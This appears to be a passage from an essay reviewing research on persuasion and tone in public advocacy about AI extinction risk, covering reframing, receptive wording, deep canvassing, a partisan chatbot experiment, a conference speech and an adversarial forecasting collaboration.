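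The difference matters for public posts. If half the readers are at 2 on the scale and half at 6, the conservative advertisement does about half a standard deviation worse on average than the neutral one, and the liberal advertisement does about a quarter of a standard deviation worse. Advocates who cannot control who reads a message may do best to leave out party signals. This agrees with the finding that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people heard it was biased against their party.

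A moral argument about AI probably would not produce losses this large. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues designed the advertisements to provoke a clash and expect weaker effects from ordinary moral reframing. The three versions also described different activities, so some liberals may have objected to neighbourhood watch groups rather than to the conservative language.

### Wording that shows receptiveness

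An advocate can also keep the same values and identity but show more interest in the other side. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied the language people use to show they are willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They trained an algorithm to recognise this language, then applied it to government executives' discussions of contentious policies.

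Executives whom the algorithm and their discussion partners rated as more receptive were considered better teammates, advisers and workplace representatives. The executives' self-ratings did not predict this. People may therefore believe they are being open-minded when their partners don't see them that way. In follow-up research, people told to sound receptive tended to become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said.

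Minson, one of the researchers, presents the approach in *Four steps to help people feel listened to* (2023) as a set of language habits that people can easily learn. Her four steps are to hedge claims, emphasise agreement, acknowledge the other person's view and put points positively. Someone might say "I understand that you worry about losing the lead to China, and I think tests could help us keep it" instead of "You're wrong that tests would hand China the lead."

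When Yeomans and colleagues gave writers instructions for receptive wording, based on their algorithm, readers saw the writers as more desirable partners and their messages as more persuasive. This is good evidence that receptive wording improves a relationship, but weaker evidence that it changes opinions, because people can call a message persuasive and keep their own view, as some participants did in the AI Impacts polls. Receptiveness may also matter less for recognised experts, since a few small experiments found that they were more persuasive when they were rude.

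A later paper is titled *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*. If receptiveness does spread from one person to the other in arguments about AI, a receptive reply could make the next comment more civil, just as hostile comments can encourage more hostility.

### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing brings this kind of exchange to people's doorsteps. A canvasser asks for the person's opinion without judging it, invites them to talk about a time when others treated them unfairly, and tells a similar story in return. The canvasser aims to help people connect a group they feel distant from with their own experience.

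The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in randomised field trials. In their best-known trial, in Miami, canvassers talked with some voters about transgender people and with others about recycling. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice, and the effect was still present months later, whereas many persuasive effects fade within weeks. In later trials, which included conversations about immigrants, exchanging stories without judgment seemed essential, because conversations that left this out and relied on arguments did not have the same lasting effect.

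The method is better suited to reducing prejudice than to persuading people of a forecast, because most people can remember being excluded but have no comparable memory of losing control of a superintelligence. A canvasser could ask about a time when the listener could not challenge a decision made by a machine or a company. This might build concern about present harms, but it is unknown whether that concern would extend to extinction. The method is also slow because each conversation requires a trained canvasser and a listener who is willing to talk.

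### Agreement from an unexpected side

People expect members of the other party to disagree with them, so an argument with one confirms that expectation. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, proposed that a conversation reduces hostility more when it contradicts the expectation.

In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in the United States each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards each party, from 0 to 100. The following changes are relative to people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion:

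| Chatbot | Difference in warmth between own party and other party | Satisfaction with the conversation (1 to 5) | Willingness to have such discussions again (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

When a chatbot representing the other party agreed with people, they became warmer towards that party by about four points. When a chatbot representing their own party disagreed with them, they mainly became cooler towards their own side, which fewer advocates would count as a success. The result for a chatbot from the other party that disagreed is less certain, because it disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

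None of the conversations made people's own positions more moderate or more extreme. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, the effects on warmth were gone. The only remaining difference was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their position.

The experiment also had no group without a conversation. Talking with an ally who agreed may have increased hostility towards the other party, which would make the improvement in the other groups look larger than it was. The comparison is still relevant online, where people often talk to those who agree with them.

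The method might help with AI if the parties take opposing sides. A Republican who calls for safety tests would then surprise Democrats and could weaken the idea that the issue belongs to one party. For now, voters in both parties mostly want AI kept under human control, so such a call would be less surprising.

### A speech to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, combined several of these approaches when he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including Trump administration staff. Miller thought AI safety advocates, most of whom he considers left-leaning, were ignoring potential allies while Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress.

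He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, then argued that superintelligence would ruin five things his listeners cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the speech on the last four, because he had found that people often dismissed extinction as speculative or distant. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate, and called superintelligence a false god. He also urged listeners to stigmatise its developers as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith".

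Miller judged the speech a success because it drew good questions and interest from conservative media. But nobody surveyed the audience before and after, and people already suspicious of AI companies may have been the most likely to approach him. The speech shows how the techniques can be used, but it isn't evidence that they work.

Some readers who wanted action on AI risk objected. One asked whether Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, really shared the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering, and said it would be manipulative to pretend he did. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic. He did not oppose modest genetic selection but did oppose replacing humanity with machines. He also thought many atheists in AI safety were too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

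Others doubted that the alliance would last. One reader argued that many complaints at the conference were about AI having liberal values, so a company could satisfy those critics with a conservative chatbot that was no safer.

The dispute about tone mostly concerned Miller's posts on X, formerly Twitter. One critic called them overly aggressive, even by that site's looser standards. Miller answered that X was for influence and persuasion, and that he used different styles there, on podcasts and in academic writing. He also rejected the word "aggressive", which he reserved for physical violence. The exchange took place just after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and Miller said calling speech aggression was usually an excuse for censorship. The critic replied that in ordinary use the word includes speech.

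Miller's defence assumes that audiences stay separate, but journalists quoted the speech, and it soon reached liberals and AI researchers, including people it described as enemies. The charity experiment suggests that the loss among these readers could exceed the gain in the room. An advocate might accept that loss if the people in the room have more power over policy, as Miller believed they did.

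### Eight weeks of disagreement

If tone were the main obstacle to agreement about AI existential risk, people who discussed it patiently should move closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at such a discussion in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

The institute recruited 11 people concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

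| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, such as extinction or a major fall in population | 30% | 40% |

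The discussion closed at most about a fifth of the original gap between the groups, and many participants said their views had changed for other reasons. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants disagreed about how quickly AI would surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. They also drew on different precedents. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern among podcast guests.

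The two groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said a demonstration of dangerous abilities would persuade them. Asking the same people again after the AI incidents of 2026 would show whether their views had changed.

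The lack of agreement does not show which group was wrong. One reader of the results suggested that concerned people need long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history. Another answered that long arguments about the future usually fail, and that an argument that cannot persuade good forecasters is probably weak. On this view, more persuasive wording would be a mistake because it would lead people towards a conclusion the evidence does not support.

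The project also had no comparison group that argued rudely, so it cannot measure the effect of courtesy. Hostility might have ended the discussion in the first week. The project does show that good manners, time and mutual understanding are not enough to produce agreement when people have firm views and weigh evidence differently. The participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, which made agreement especially hard.

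People new to the subject seem easier to persuade. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, those with little prior knowledge raised their estimates most, and their confidence in those estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A considerate tone may therefore help an advocate more with bystanders and newcomers, who are still deciding whom to listen to, than with committed opponents, though this is an inference from two small studies without control groups.

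### Rewriting a hostile paragraph

Suppose an advocate wants to persuade a Republican who likes technology and distrusts regulation, and starts with this draft:

> Only a brainwashed tech bro still thinks AI is safe. Greedy companies are building machines that nobody knows how to control, and they could kill us all. You must demand compulsory safety tests, or you are part of the problem.

Each version below keeps the warning about extinction and the call for tests. The last column shows what supports the change.

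| Approach | New wording | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove insults, labels and orders | Companies are building AI that nobody yet knows how to control, and losing control could mean human extinction. Congress should require safety tests. | Supported on other topics: the argument seems more rational and provokes less reactance, but opinions change little on average |
| Moral reframing | We owe it to our children to protect the country we inherited. Companies are building AI that nobody yet knows how to control, and it could end human life. Congress should require safety tests. | Mixed: worked for health insurance, failed twice for AI in health care |
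| Shared identity | I'm a Republican and I've opposed most new regulation. But companies are building AI that nobody yet knows how to control, and it could end human life. Congress should require safety tests. | Weak: the conservative speaker had no special advantage with Republicans on the meat tax |
| Receptive wording | I understand why you distrust new rules, and I agree that AI has helped many people. I think companies could lose control of more advanced systems, which might mean human extinction. Would safety tests be worth the cost to you? | Supported for how readers see the writer and the message; not tested on beliefs about AI |
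| Unexpected agreement | I'm a Democrat, and I agree with you that Washington often writes bad rules. I still want Congress to require safety tests, because companies could lose control of advanced AI and cause human extinction. | Supported for short-term warmth between parties; no effect on positions |

The plain version is the safest choice for a public post because it gives neither party a reason to feel excluded. The others suit a known audience better, and two of them depend on who the speaker is. A Democrat who claims to be a Republican is lying, and anyone who finds out will have good reason to distrust the warning.

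In receptive wording, "could" and "might" are honest if the speaker is unsure, but someone who thinks extinction is likely should say so and can still acknowledge the reader's concerns. The closing question in the receptive version draws on deep canvassing, though a single question in a post is a poor substitute for a doorstep conversation.

A researcher could test all six paragraphs, including the hostile one, by randomly assigning each reader to one of them. With about 2,400 Republicans, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two paragraphs, before correcting for the number of comparisons. Giving the same paragraphs to Democrats would show how much support each one loses among readers it wasn't meant for.
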